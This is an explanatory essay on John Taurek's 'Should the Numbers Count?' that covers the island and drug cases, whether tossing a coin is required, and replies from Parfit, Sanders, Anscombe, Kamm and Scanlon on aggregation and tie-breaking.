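# Taurek's island and the coin toss: should we save the larger group, or give everyone a chance?

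## What is the island case, and what did Taurek say about it?

The numbers problem is a question in moral philosophy about whom to rescue. A rescuer can save either of two groups of people but not both, and has no special tie to anyone in either group. Should the rescuer save the larger group just because it is larger? Most people think so, as do most philosophers who have written about it. John Taurek disagreed in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), and said he would toss a coin in many cases of this kind.

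His essay has drawn replies for almost fifty years. Critics who reject the coin toss still disagree about which step of his argument fails. A few philosophers accept his conclusion, and others defend a lottery that gives the larger group a better chance but still gives the smaller group some chance. *Counting Years of Life* (2026) proposes to keep the spirit of Taurek's argument by considering how many years a person can expect to live.

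### The island and the drug

Late in the essay Taurek describes a volcanic island where a large crowd waits for evacuation at the north end and a handful of people wait at the southern tip. The only Coast Guard ship in the area is midway between them. Its captain, convinced by Taurek's argument, flips a coin and heads south. The crew are amazed, the government is dismayed and the press is furious. Taurek gives no figures for the two groups. He asks where the captain should head "first", but he later writes of the handful left to die, so the ship evidently has time for only one trip.

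Taurek introduces this scene as an objection to his view, though it is easy to mistake it for an illustration of what he recommends. He expects some readers to find the captain's conduct so absurd that it becomes a "formidable embarrassment" to everything he has argued up to that point.

The argument rests on a smaller example, which Taurek took from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), doctors are about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug, without which he will die. Five more patients then arrive, and a fifth of that dose would save each of them. "We feel bound to let one man die rather than many," Foot writes. She doesn't defend the remark, because she thought it uncontroversial and used the case only for comparison. She wanted to know why we may withhold the drug from one man to save five,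 yet may not kill a man to make a life-saving serum from his body. Her answer was that in the drug case two duties to give aid conflict, while in the serum case a duty to give aid conflicts with a duty not to injure. Taurek's problem is only about whom to aid, since nobody in it proposes to kill anyone.

Taurek changed Foot's example. Her doctors are apparently handing out a hospital's stock, but in his version the drug belongs to the rescuer. He also named the one patient David. David is first a friend of the rescuer, then the owner of the drug, and finally a stranger like the other five, so it helps to check which version someone is citing. In the basic version all six are strangers. David needs the whole supply to live, and each of the others needs a fifth of it.

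"Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" Taurek asks. Heads, the five get the drug; tails, David gets it. He then imagines an incredulous reader who wants to know whether he would still flip a coin with fifty people on one side and one on the other. He answers that he would, special considerations apart, because he cannot see why adding people should change anything. (His reason, in brief, is that the losses of different people do not add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers.)

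### The terms of the debate

A *conflict case* is a situation in which we can save one group or another, but not both, and have no special tie to anyone in either. *Numbers scepticism* is the view that a group's size alone gives us no moral reason to save it rather than a smaller one. It opposes *saving the greater number*, the rule that we should save the larger group outright in any conflict case.

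These labels come from *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (Lang and Lawlor 2016), which also describes the principle behind the coin toss. The principle is to give everyone the highest chance of rescue that everyone else can have too. The word "highest" is needed because letting all six people die also gives them equal chances, of zero. The highest equal chance is one half with two separate groups and one third with three, when the rescuer needs something other than a coin. An *equal-chance lottery* is any draw that gives each group the same chance, whatever its size.

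A *weighted lottery* gives each group some chance of being saved, with a better chance for the larger group. In its most familiar form, the *proportional lottery*, each group's chance equals its share of all the people at risk.

Numbers scepticism is a claim about reasons, and by itself it implies nothing about whether to toss a coin. A numbers sceptic could simply pick a group, and several do. In a 1967 reply to Foot, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe saw nothing wrong in saving the one. Doggett points out in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (2009) that she saw no need for a coin either. Taurek learned of her note only after he had written his essay.

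### What Taurek grants about the captain

Taurek does not say that the captain should flip a coin, though retellings of the island case often attribute this view to him. The lecture notes in Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021), for example, are clear and mostly accurate, but they attribute to him the belief that the captain should flip a coin unless the islanders have agreed on some other policy for their boat. Taurek writes of the common opinion that the captain has a duty to sail straight north, "I don't wish to deny that this may indeed be his duty." He asks where the duty comes from, and objects only to the answer that the captain must go north because the death of the many would be, in itself, a worse thing than the death of the few.

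Taurek also argues that because the ship is not the captain's own and the people in danger have equal claims on it, the captain must follow whatever policy those people could have agreed on beforehand. They might well have agreed to save as many as possible. When people already know which end of the island they live on, Taurek doubts that such a policy shows equal concern for each of them. But he doesn't say the captain should flip a coin in that case either, and he ends the essay by asking whether the policy does show equal concern.

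Taurek supports this diagnosis by comparing the captain with a private citizen who owns a boat. If the citizen sails south because people dear to him are there, most of us will not say he violated a duty, though some may say that going north would have been better. If the captain sails south for the same reason, we think he has wronged the people in the north. Taurek infers that our quick verdict on the captain depends on ownership and office rather than numbers alone.

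Taurek's comparison shows that a public officer may not act on friendships that a private person may act on, but his argument needs more than that. In both versions, the rescuer has friends in the south. Testing numbers scepticism would require a private boat owner who is close to nobody at either end, and Taurek does not discuss how people would judge that case. Many would presumably still expect the owner to go north. The case is the same as the drug case, with a boat in place of the drug, and Taurek acknowledges that most people's first judgement about the drug case is against him.

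### Is the coin a duty?

Readers also disagree about Taurek's view of the drug case. In an early and typical summary, Sanders (1988) writes in *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count* that Taurek thinks one "ought to flip a coin". Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, finds the same reading in several later authors and argues that all of them are mistaken. On Doggett's account, Taurek thinks the rescuer should save one of the groups and may save either, with or without flipping a coin.

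Taurek's wording is part of the case for this. When he asks what one should do if all six are strangers, he begins, "First, let me suggest what I would do in many such cases," but he never makes a second suggestion. He is also "inclined" to give equal chances, and he says that doing so would "seem" to best express his equal concern. These are odd phrases for laying down a duty, especially from a writer who elsewhere carefully separates what he would do from what he is obliged to do.

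Taurek's arguments support the conclusion that a rescuer may save the smaller group. One of them supposes that David is the rescuer's friend. Taurek reasons that a duty to save the five strangers would not vanish merely because the rescuer likes David. Yet the rescuer may give David the drug, so there was no such duty in the first place. A rescuer who saves David gives the five no chance at all.

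Doggett adds that Taurek told Frances Kamm, a philosopher who has written extensively on the numbers problem, that his interest in it began with a conflict among his own children, to each of whom he was deeply attached. Doggett observes that it would be strange to think a father must toss a coin in such a conflict and does wrong if he settles it by eeny-meeny-miney-moe.

Sung (2022) gives a sharper argument in *Never Just Save the Few*. Suppose Taurek did think that we have a duty to give everyone an equal chance. Friendship would then have to override that duty, since he plainly thinks the rescuer may give the drug to David without tossing a coin. But he dismissed the duty to save the greater number on the grounds that a duty which gives way to merely liking someone must be feeble. He could reply that the duty to toss a coin holds only when other things are equal, and that friendship makes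 them unequal. A defender of saving the greater number can make the same reply, though, and then the argument from friendship fails. So Taurek cannot consistently hold both that argument and a duty to toss a coin.

The usual reading still has some support. Taurek remarks that any preference he showed among six strangers would need some grounding to avoid looking arbitrary, which suggests that he would be uneasy about simply picking. The captain on the island also turns to a coin toss once Taurek's argument has persuaded him, which he would not need to do if he had learned only that either course was permissible. *Save the Five* (2025) accepts that Taurek never asserts a requirement to randomize, but takes randomizing to be his preferred view. It divides his followers into "randomizing" Taurekians, who think equal chances are obligatory, and "simple" Taurekians, who allow the rescuer to just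 choose either group.

The reading that best fits the essay falls between these. According to Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, Taurek thinks tossing a coin best expresses equal concern, but is neither a duty nor morally better than saving one group outright. This accounts for the passages on both sides. Taurek says he is moved to toss the coin because, by hypothesis, he cares equally about all six. A rescuer who cares more about David does not meet that condition, and so breaks no rule by skipping the toss. Sung's dilemma then does not arise, because there is no duty for the friendship to override.

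A remark near the end of the essay supports Muñoz. Taurek imagines islanders who own an evacuation ship and are willing to use it for their poorer neighbours on another island. He says they could rescue the neighbours in order of IQ or social importance without violating anyone's rights, and will reject that policy only if they want to treat everyone equally. Doggett goes too far in citing these pages as evidence that, for Taurek, choosing the richest or the smartest would wrong the others. Taurek says this of people who share a claim on the ship, and he denies that outsiders have any right against such a choice.

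Lang and Lawlor had earlier written that Taurek thinks we should determine whom to save by tossing a coin. They now credit Doggett with spotting the imprecision, and describe Taurek as holding that the coin toss is permissible but not required. Showing that nobody has a duty to toss a coin therefore does not refute Taurek's numbers scepticism. Sung objects to simply picking the smaller group. Sung argues that anyone who gives even a little credence to the duty to save the greater number should avoid that option, since saving the larger group is permissible both on that view and on Taurek's. Sung concedes that the argument no longer favours saving the larger group outright if the rescuer also takes seriously a duty to hold a lottery.

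### The options Taurek leaves out

In his first footnote, Taurek lists three options for a rescuer: help one person or group, help an entirely different group, or help nobody. He sets the last aside and says he is not arguing that it is wrong. Doggett takes him to assume a duty to save someone, which is a fair guess about what Taurek believed, but Taurek does not commit himself to it in the footnote. As *Save the Five* points out, few of his arguments would matter if there were no duty to rescue.

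The footnote also mentions a puzzle that Robert Schwartz had put to Taurek. Suppose a rescuer can save A alone, both A and B, or C alone. This is an *overlap case*, in which some person, here A, belongs to more than one of the groups the rescuer could save. Taurek admits that it is not completely obvious what someone with his views should say about it. He reports that Schwartz worked out an approach that seemed compatible with those views, but he does not describe it.

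Taurek can hold that saving all five is better than giving four of them their doses and pouring the last fifth away, although one might think the two equally good if numbers never mattered. As Muñoz (2022) explains in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, he can adopt the *Pareto principle*, on which we should prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Saving the fifth patient is better for that patient and no worse for the others. Taurek does not state the principle himself, but it follows naturally from his concern for each person individually and requires no adding up. His scepticism therefore applies where a gain for some people is a loss for others, as it is between David and the five.

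### One against five under three policies

With these options set aside, a rescuer choosing between David and the five strangers can compare three policies. The last column of the table gives the expected number of survivors, which is the average over many repetitions of the same choice.

| Policy | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
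| Save the larger group outright | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.33 |

The coin toss saves five people half the time and one person the other half, so it saves (5 + 1)/2 = 3 people on average. The proportional lottery saves an average of 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 = 26/6, or about 4.33. One could run it by drawing one of the six names from a hat. If David's name comes up, he gets the drug, and if any other name comes up, the other five all get it. The philosopher Jens Timmermann's *individualist lottery* works this way. It draws one person at equal odds, saves that person, and then saves everyone who can be saved along with them. It matches the proportional lottery here, but the two can differ when groups overlap.

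If David's chance of survival is p, the five survive with probability 1 − p, and the expected number of survivors is p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. All three rows follow from this formula. Any increase in David's chance lowers the chance of each of the five by the same amount. Compared with saving the five outright, the proportional lottery gives David a one-sixth chance and lowers the expected number of survivors by two thirds of a life. The coin lowers it by two lives. With fifty people against one, the coin saves 25.5 people on average, while saving the larger group outright saves fifty.

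The table has no row for the simple Taurekian, because a rescuer who merely picks a group has not fixed anybody's chances. Taurek could accept every figure in the last column and still deny that they count against the coin toss. Each figure is the sum of six people's separate chances, and he sees no reason why that sum should matter to the rescuer when it would not matter to David and, in his view, should not.

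## Why did Taurek think the numbers should not count?

Taurek gives four arguments for refusing to weigh that sum. One begins with what David may do with his own drug. Another holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. He also argues that the losses of different people do not add up, and that rescuing people is unlike rescuing valuable objects. Critics had answered all four by 1988, though the disagreement about adding up losses is still open.

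### David's drug and the rescuer's

The argument from friendship assumed that a real duty to the five would still bind a rescuer who likes David. Taurek supports this with two examples. If the five had made a contract for the drug, a rescuer who preferred David would find the contract harder to keep but would still have to keep it. An army doctor with only a little of the army's supply of a drug left must treat five soldiers rather than one foreigner, even if the doctor knows and likes the foreigner.

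Some readers will answer that it is simply wrong to favour David. For them Taurek has a longer argument:

1. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it and let five strangers die without doing wrong.
2. If a person may spare himself a loss rather than spare someone else a loss, then anyone with no special obligations may make the same choice on his behalf.
3. So a rescuer who owns the drug and likes David may give it to him.
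4. Liking David could not cancel a real duty to save the five.
5. So a rescuer who likes nobody in particular has no duty to save the five either.

Taurek hopes that most readers will agree that David may keep his drug. None of the five has a right to it, and if they killed him to get it they would be murderers. The controversial step extends David's permission to other people. Taurek's reason is that one person is permitted to care about another's welfare as much as that other person does. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, explains the step by treating the rescuer as David's accomplice. If David may save himself, he may do so with help, and then the helper does nothing wrong by bringing him the drug.

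The premise does not require the rescuer to like the person he saves, so it also covers strangers. Suppose a bystander can save one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the second stranger may keep his arm and let the first one die, then the bystander may save the arm too. Taurek accepts this. He suspects that people who object half believe they ought to give up an arm for a stranger's life, doubt that they could do it, and find the demand easier to make when the arm is someone else's. When the losses are unequal enough, he would spare the person who stands to lose more, but he thinks that in those cases the other person should make the same choice.

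The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He set out three claims about the arm case that cannot all be true:

- If it costs us nothing either way, we ought to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm.
- We need not save a stranger's life at the cost of our own arm.
- Whether we ought to save the stranger cannot depend on whether it costs us nothing or costs us an arm.

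Taurek rejects the claim that we ought to save the life when we would lose nothing by doing so. Strict utilitarians, who want us to maximise total wellbeing, say we must give up our own arm to save it. Parfit expects almost everyone else to think that our own loss matters. On this view the permission to favour oneself is *agent-relative*. I may save my own arm because it is mine, and a bystander has no such reason. In the same way, David may keep the drug because he would die without it. The accomplice version fails because the helper loses nothing by taking the drug to the five instead.

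I think this reply succeeds against the argument as Taurek stated it, because he never considers agent-relative permissions. Parfit also claims that, on Taurek's view, we need not relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. This claim is weaker, because Taurek says it might not be unseemly for a person facing agony to ask someone else to bear a minor pain, and his limit on unequal losses may well cover the case.

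A rescuer might also favour David out of affection. If we love David, Parfit says, his death would be a terrible loss to us, and that loss can release us from a duty to strangers. Contracts and military duties may bind us even when we would suffer such a loss, but it doesn't follow that every duty does. If David is a mere acquaintance, Parfit thinks few people would let the rescuer choose him over the five. Sanders complains that one early critic, Kavka (1979), in *The numbers should count*, missed that Taurek had picked a mere acquaintance to keep the duties of friendship out of the example. The complaint is a little hard on Kavka, because Taurek introduces David as someone he knows and likes but later calls him a friend.

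A follower of Taurek can still hold that we may save an acquaintance, but the permission must then come from something other than what we stand to lose. Most later defences of saving the few are attempts to identify that source.

Charles Fried, a legal philosopher at Harvard, took Taurek's side in a letter, objecting that Parfit's criticism worked only if there was no distinction between obligation and supererogation (doing good beyond what duty demands). In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1979) replied that he had relied on that distinction when he said that a great enough sacrifice can release us from having to save the five.

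The letter also contained an argument about heroic rescues. Suppose someone can save one stranger or five, and either rescue would take a great personal sacrifice. Nobody could criticise this person for doing neither, so Fried inferred that nobody could criticise them for saving the one. Parfit asked him to imagine a rescuer who could, by making a great sacrifice, save either Fried's life or Fried's umbrella. We could not criticise the rescuer for doing neither, but we could criticise them for saving the umbrella.

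Fried had admitted that saving the one for no reason would be "perverse". He was more concerned with people who have a reason, such as wanting a profession in which they will save a fifth as many lives as they might have saved in another. Parfit thought that the sacrifice of giving up a chosen profession could justify saving fewer people, without Fried's argument. Taurek would not have made Fried's admission, since he sees no reason to prefer saving the five. The exchange between Fried and Parfit also does not bear directly on Taurek's main example, in which the rescuer has nothing to gain or lose from either outcome.

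### Worse for whom?

The usual case for saving the five is that their deaths would be worse than David's. Taurek has David ask "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five if they died, and worse for David if he did. Some people will say that the five deaths are worse, period, and not for anyone in particular. Taurek says he cannot give a satisfactory account of what this judgement means, but he still argues against it. If one outcome were worse in this sense, everyone ought to prefer the other, and failing to do so would be a moral shortcoming. Taurek thinks David has no moral shortcoming if he would rather live while the five die, so he concludes that their deaths are not worse in this sense.

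Parfit considers two readings of Taurek and thinks that neither works. Taurek may mean that no outcome is ever simply worse than another. But he also seems to assume that, special obligations aside, our only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse. Together these claims leave us with no reason to prevent anything, including an outcome that is worse for everyone. Taurek may instead mean that some outcomes are worse than others, but that five deaths are not worse than one. Parfit replies that preferring the worse outcome does not always show a moral fault, because the better outcome may demand too great a sacrifice, so David can admit that five deaths are worse than one and still want to live.

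The reply about sacrifice seems right to me, but Taurek can escape the other objection by dropping the assumption that we help people only to prevent worse outcomes. He can say that a rescuer has a reason to save each person because of what that person would lose. This explains why we should not let all six die, and it fits with the Pareto principle, which Kavka also accepts. It is not eccentric to doubt that anything is worse, period, since *Save the Five* lists Foot, Peter Geach, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Richard Kraut among those who expressed a similar view.

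But once Taurek avoids the problem this way, his argument proves less than he wanted. It removes one reason for saving the five, but there could still be others. He gives one himself when he says that the Coast Guard captain might have to go north because the islanders agreed to it.

*Taurek's Three Arguments* gives a version that avoids some of this trouble. The challenge is to find a single meaning of "worse" on which five deaths are worse than one and a benevolent person tries to prevent the worse outcome. We can say that losing five paintings is worse than losing one, but saving paintings is not benevolence. A benevolent person responds to what is worse for someone, and in that sense each outcome is worse for somebody. An opponent will answer that a person who cares about all six should notice that one outcome is worse for five of them and the other for only one. Whether that difference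 matters depends on whether we may add their losses together.

### Headaches and migraines

*Aggregation* means adding up different people's losses or benefits and weighing the total against someone else's. Taurek mocks it by imagining one of the five pleading with David. The man admits that his own future happiness would not justify David's death, since David might be just as happy. He then points to a second person, and a third, and asks David to consider the total for all five. Taurek finds this "comical" and outrageous.

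Suppose I, a stranger, would escape a lesser pain if you agreed to bear a considerable one. Taurek thinks you have no reason to agree. If a second stranger would also escape a lesser pain, you have no reason to bear yours for that person either, and Taurek thinks "that is all there is to it", however many people join us. Many minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He asks why a bystander should care about the number of headaches if the people who have them should not. In the drug case, he concludes that if the five die, no one suffers a loss five times as great as David's would be. He does not say that the bystander must spare you because your pain is greater.

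Taurek's argument has two gaps. He assumes that if no single member of the group can give you a good reason, the group cannot either, which anyone who believes in aggregation will deny. He also moves from whether you must accept a loss to whether a bystander must let you suffer it. Parfit's point about agent-relative permissions also applies here, since you may refuse to bear the greater pain because it would be yours, but the bystander does not have that reason.

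Parfit's main reply is that we can add up suffering across people as well as within one person. Fifty headaches may together be as bad as a migraine, even though they are not the same thing. I might reasonably choose one migraine over fifty headaches because I would suffer more from the headaches. Taurek does not object to sums within one person's life. Parfit thinks "about as much suffering" means the same thing when the fifty headaches are spread across fifty people. Taurek cannot object that we are unable to compare different people's pain, because he does so himself when he writes of a pain fifty times more intense.

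Parfit found the same thought in C. S. Lewis's *The Problem of Pain*. Lewis says that if two people in a room have equally intense toothaches, nobody in the room suffers twice that amount, and that a million more sufferers would add no more pain. Parfit asks why we should not also require that the whole sum be felt at a single moment. By that standard, the greatest possible amount of suffering might be something nobody would mind, since we can put up with almost any pain if it is short enough. He thinks Lewis confused two claims, either of which could be Taurek's view: the factual claim that the suffering of more people is not more suffering, and the moral claim that it does not matter more.

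Sanders rejects Taurek's conclusion but agrees with him on this point. He says that a thousand headaches are worse for one person than a migraine largely because they wear that person down, which doesn't happen when a thousand people have one headache each. Parfit had already accepted that the headaches might be easier to bear if a different person had each one. He held that some larger number of headaches would still add up to more suffering, but his only support for this was the thought that more people in pain means more pain.

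Taurek's rejoinder appeared in print only in 2021, in *Principles and persons*, McMahan's collection honouring Parfit. He suspects that the sum of different people's pain is a "metaphysical fiction", and he calls pain and suffering "magnitudes that cannot be added or summed across individuals". This is a factual claim, and it seems to me harder to defend than the moral claim that the sum gives us no reason to favour the group. Taurek allows a sum for one person who has a headache on Monday and another on Tuesday, even though that person never feels both at once. He could answer that the same person has to live through both days. That would be a good reason to think the sum within one life matters more to someone, but it does not show that there is no sum across lives. He would do better to grant that the sum exists and say that it gives us no reason to favour the group because nobody suffers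 it. He would then need an argument for that moral claim.

Taurek's best support for his view is that many people already refuse to add up small harms. They would save one person from a terrible harm rather than spare any number of people a trivial one, and Taurek calls his view a natural extension of this. Parfit suggests other explanations for their choice, including that they may care most about whoever would be worst off. If so, they should not always put the greater harm first. For instance, they would not save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis, since anyone not helped would have both conditions.

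To rule this explanation out, he constructs a case in which the people we don't help would be equally badly off, whoever they are. Yesterday many people were in agony, while one person, Z, had only minor pain. Today we can save either Z from a day of agony or each of the others from a day of minor pain. Whoever we leave will have had one day of each. Someone who would still help Z, however many others there are, cannot say that this prevents more suffering, because even for Z a thousand of the minor pains would be worse than the agony. They may have to agree with Taurek, or they may say that one moral claim can be more urgent than another even if denying it would not be the worse outcome. Parfit points out that anyone who takes the second view can still save a million people rather than one when all of them face the same harm.

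This middle position is now common. Pummer, in *Saving the Many or the Few*, calls it "limited addition". On this view, we add harms together only when they are close enough in size. In his example, Jones is getting agonising electric shocks from equipment that we need to show billions of people a funny commercial. Many of us think we must free Jones, however large the audience. But suppose we can save one person from intense pain, many people from moderate pain, or a great many people from mild pain. If each pain is close enough to the next, we should choose the many over the one, and the great many over the many. Yet intense and mild pain are too far apart to compare by numbers, so we should also choose the one over the great many. Every option then seems wrong. Defenders reply that a choice among three options can differ from a choice between two. Taurek avoids the problem because he never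 adds pains together, but he would toss a coin between saving one life and saving fifty.

### Six objects in a fire

Taurek also explains why he thinks people want to count. If six objects of equal value were in a burning house, five in one room and one in another, and he had time to reach only one room, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. He thinks those who would have him count people want him to value people in the same way, and he can't. He cares about what happens to a person because the person cares. A man would miss a lost arm, unlike Michelangelo's Pietà. Taurek is concerned with the loss to the individual, "not the loss of the individual".

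The contrast between objects and people depends on the previous argument. The losses of the five objects add up because one owner would suffer them all. If each of the six objects belonged to a different person, Taurek would have no more reason to count objects than he has to count people.

Sanders accepts the distinction between a loss to someone and a loss of someone, and argues that both can matter. He imagines a pilot whose cargo of explosives is about to destroy a planet of ten billion people. The pilot can divert the ship by firing a rocket, but this will kill a lone astronaut. Sanders agrees that the planet's destruction would be no greater loss to any single person than the astronaut's death would be to the astronaut. But he argues that if the losses to people give the pilot no reason to choose either way, the pilot should consider the loss of people. They are worth saving because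 they are people, and on that basis it makes sense to count them. Taurek suggested placing one victim on each of ten billion planets instead, so that the loss of a whole civilisation would not influence anyone's judgement.

Sanders also asks why Taurek may prefer David. David stands to lose no more than any of the five, so if only losses to people matter, Taurek seems to have no reason to prefer him. Perhaps Taurek values David more, in which case he does treat people somewhat as he treats objects. Sanders reports that Taurek answered this in a discussion in California in 1980, saying that he feels a special empathy with David and so cares more about what David will lose. Sanders doubts that this differs much from valuing David more.

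According to Sanders, Taurek would also deny that tossing a coin expresses indifference. On this account, tossing the coin is a way to acknowledge that all six people face equal losses, and it would be wrong to save the one because he has a red sweater and red is your favourite colour. This is firmer than anything in Taurek's essay, and it is some evidence that he thought a rescuer of strangers should not simply pick whom to save. The evidence is not conclusive, because Sanders mixes what Taurek said with what he thinks Taurek would say.

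Sanders concludes that Taurek needs the principle of equal concern to exclude every thought that people are worth saving in themselves, and that Taurek gives no argument for excluding it. That criticism seems fair. Taurek reports that he would take little interest in people "as merely intact objects", which are nearly as common as toadstools, but other people may feel differently. Sanders admits that he, too, has only intuition to support his view. He offers a compromise to anyone who still favors the coin toss in small cases. Equal concern might decide between one person and five, and the numbers might decide beyond some threshold.

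### Saving the few without a coin

The view that we may save the smaller group without tossing a coin goes back to Anscombe. Pummer restates the argument of "Who Is Wronged?", her short reply to Foot, using a choice between saving three drowning people and saving one. Saving the one wrongs nobody, and if it were wrong it would have to wrong somebody, so it isn't wrong. The first premise is appealing because if any one of the three had been alone against the one, we could have saved either, so it is hard to see what complaint that person has now. Taurek remarks in a footnote that Anscombe, too, had noticed that none of the five people in the larger group could complain. But Anscombe did not think every choice was acceptable. In the 1979 exchange, Fried cites her for the point that a rescuer can have bad reasons, such as hatred of a racial group.

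One reply is that each of the three could complain, "You let three people die to save one, but you would not let one die to save me." Another is that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, for example because it produces less happiness than it could have. Pummer notes that many people would not accept this explanation, since it would also make it wrong to save a moderately happy person instead of a very happy one.

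In *Saving the Few* (2013) Doggett builds on that kind of case. Faced with two strangers, we may save either, even if one is happier, or is healthier and will probably live longer. According to *Save the Five*, Doggett thinks that once we reject utilitarian reasoning here, we will see five against one as a similar case, and that none of these cases requires a coin toss. The comparison is weak because the additional happiness in the first case would go to someone who already has as strong a reason to be saved as the other stranger, whereas the additional good in the drug case is the lives of other people, each with his own reason to want the drug.

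Véronique Munoz-Dardé, who took up Anscombe's argument in 2005, distinguished a duty to act from a reason that merely makes an act intelligible, so a group's larger size can make the choice to save it intelligible without making it obligatory. Kieran Setiya's *Love and the Value of a Life* (2014) starts from partiality instead. Most people agree that we may save someone we love rather than several strangers. Setiya argues that love needs no shared history, so it could be reasonable to love a stranger and save him for that reason. This would repair the step in Taurek's argument that Parfit attacked, because the rescuer would have a connection with the single person he saves.

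But it is hard to love someone you know nothing about. Pummer describes a rescuer who can send a team a mile west, where three strangers are drowning, or a mile east, where one is, and who knows nothing else about them. Many gifts to charity are like this, since donors know only how many lives each charity saves on average for a given sum. In such cases love and empathy cannot justify saving the one stranger, so a defender of saving the few must rely on Anscombe's question about who is wronged.

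Jonathan Glover answered her with an example about people stranded on rocks as the tide comes in. The lecture notes *Yes Numbers Count* (2019) present it as an arithmetic problem. If only one person is stranded, we must save that person. If two people are on one rock and one is on another, and we treat the rocks as equal, then the second person on the first rock seems to count for nothing.

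## Does a coin toss ignore the additional people?

In Glover's example, A is alone on one rock, B and C are on another, and the rescuer has time to reach only one rock. If C were not there, there would be one stranger on each rock, and few people would object to a coin toss. Taurek would still toss a coin with C there. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that this is unfair to C, because the rescuer decides exactly as if she were absent. Theirs is one of very few arguments that try to justify saving the greater number without claiming that it produces a better outcome.

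### Why Scanlon needs a tie-breaker

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon defends a form of *contractualism*, on which an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody can reasonably reject. Unlike utilitarianism, his theory includes an *individualist restriction*, which allows people to object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, not groups. In Scanlon's version of the Jones example, the viewers are watching a World Cup football match rather than a commercial, and no single viewer would lose anything comparable to Jones's pain.

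The same restriction makes it hard to explain why we should rescue B and C. If the rescuer goes to them, A can object that he will die. If the rescuer goes to A, B and C can each make the same objection. These individual objections are equally strong. B and C cannot add that there are two of them, because that would be an objection on behalf of a group. Unless C has some objection that A lacks, Scanlon seems to have no better reason than Taurek does to send the rescuer to the larger group.

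Scanlon finds one in the difference that C's presence ought to make. When only A and B are in danger, the reason to save one balances the reason to save the other, and the rescuer may save either. Now add C to B's rock. A principle that lets the rescuer go on choosing as before gives weight to A, since without him the rescuer would have to go to the other rock. It gives weight to B, who balances A. But it gives no weight to C, so she can reject it on her own behalf. Scanlon concludes that the reason to save a second person "must at least have the power to break this tie". (He also uses this argument against weighted lotteries.)

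Kamm, whose work influenced Scanlon's view, describes the idea as balancing. We pair each person on one side with one on the other, and whoever is left over determines which side to save. With five people against two, two pairs balance and three people remain.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes a 2002 reply in which Scanlon said that the part of his book on this question seemed to him the "least satisfactory".

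### Can C complain on her own?

Otsuka (2000) objected in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* that C's complaint depends on B. If we compare C with A and ignore B, the result is a tie. C's claim tips the balance only if we weigh B's claim at the same time, so Otsuka thinks Scanlon is relying on the claim of a group after all.

Suppose the rescuer tosses a coin and goes to A. C could object that the rescuer would have tossed the same coin without her. But she also has to explain why her presence should have changed the decision. If she had been alone on the second rock, she could have asked for no more than a coin toss, so her claim to anything more depends entirely on B being there too.

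Rahul Kumar defended the argument in 2001 by saying that B and C do not combine their claims, and that B is lucky to be on the same rock as C. On this account, A's claim balances B's, no claim is left to balance C's, and B is saved along with C. This doesn't seem to help much, because if we compare people one at a time, A ties with B and also with C. Kumar needs A's claim to stop counting once we have weighed it against B's, and the individualist restriction does not explain why it should.

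In *Saving the Greatest Number*, Brooks (2002) agrees with Otsuka that the argument combines claims, but denies that this makes Scanlon a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their outcomes. If the rescue might drown the rescuer, Scanlon can count the rescuer's claim to stay alive, and may conclude that nobody has a duty to go. This distinguishes his theory from consequentialism, but it doesn't apply to the two rocks, where the rescuer risks nothing, so Scanlon still has to choose between the individualist restriction and his explanation of why we should save B and C.

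In *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, Otsuka (2006) notes that most moral philosophers accept a duty to save the greater number. Otsuka finds this duty "surprisingly difficult" to support in theory, but does not defend the coin toss.

### Does C really make no difference?

In 2009 Doggett questioned the premise that Taurek's rescuer ignores C. On Taurek's view, once C arrives, the rescuer may save her and must do so if they save B. A and B make the same kind of difference to what the rescuer may do. Doggett contrasts this with an absurd view on which the rescuer must save A or B and give C a cookie. That view is unfair to C because, although she makes a difference, it is not the kind that A and B make.

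Doggett then applies the same test to the duty to save the greater number. Suppose D joins B and C on their rock. The rescuer already had to go there, so D's arrival changes only who gets into the boat, and nobody thinks the duty therefore ignores D. Or suppose C joins B while somebody else joins A. Kamm would toss a coin both before and after they arrive, without thinking that the newcomers count for nothing.

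D and C still differ. The rescuer was already coming to D's rock, and D would have broken the tie if there had been two people on the other rock. On Taurek's view, no number of people joining a rock can change where the rescuer should go, and C could reasonably complain about that. But as Doggett points out, C would be complaining about making the wrong kind of difference. That complaint assumes that additional people should help decide which group we save, which is what Kamm and Scanlon were trying to prove.

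So they need to explain how balancing works. After Otsuka's criticism, Kamm's *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005) returned to what balancing and tie-breaking mean. Doggett considers several possible accounts and rejects them all.

If balancing means pairing off people from the two groups and acting for whoever is left, then doctors who just see which group is larger don't balance, yet they do nothing wrong. If balancing is only counting, a rescuer who already knows the numbers doesn't need to do it. Doggett compares balancing to a rigged ballot, since we know the result before we start.

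Balancing might instead mean that the reason to save A and the reason to save B cancel out, leaving only the reason to save C. But if they cancelled out when only A and B were in danger, the rescuer would have no reason to save anyone. So they would have to cancel out only when C is also in danger, and it is hard to see why a threat to C's life should remove the reason to save B.

The most natural account is that reasons add up, so the reasons to save B and C together outweigh the reason to save A. Doggett objects with a case called Finger. Fred and George are dying, and we have enough medicine to save only one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, so if we save George, we can use the rest to save Helga's finger. If reasons add up, we must save George, but Doggett and Kamm both think we may still save Fred.

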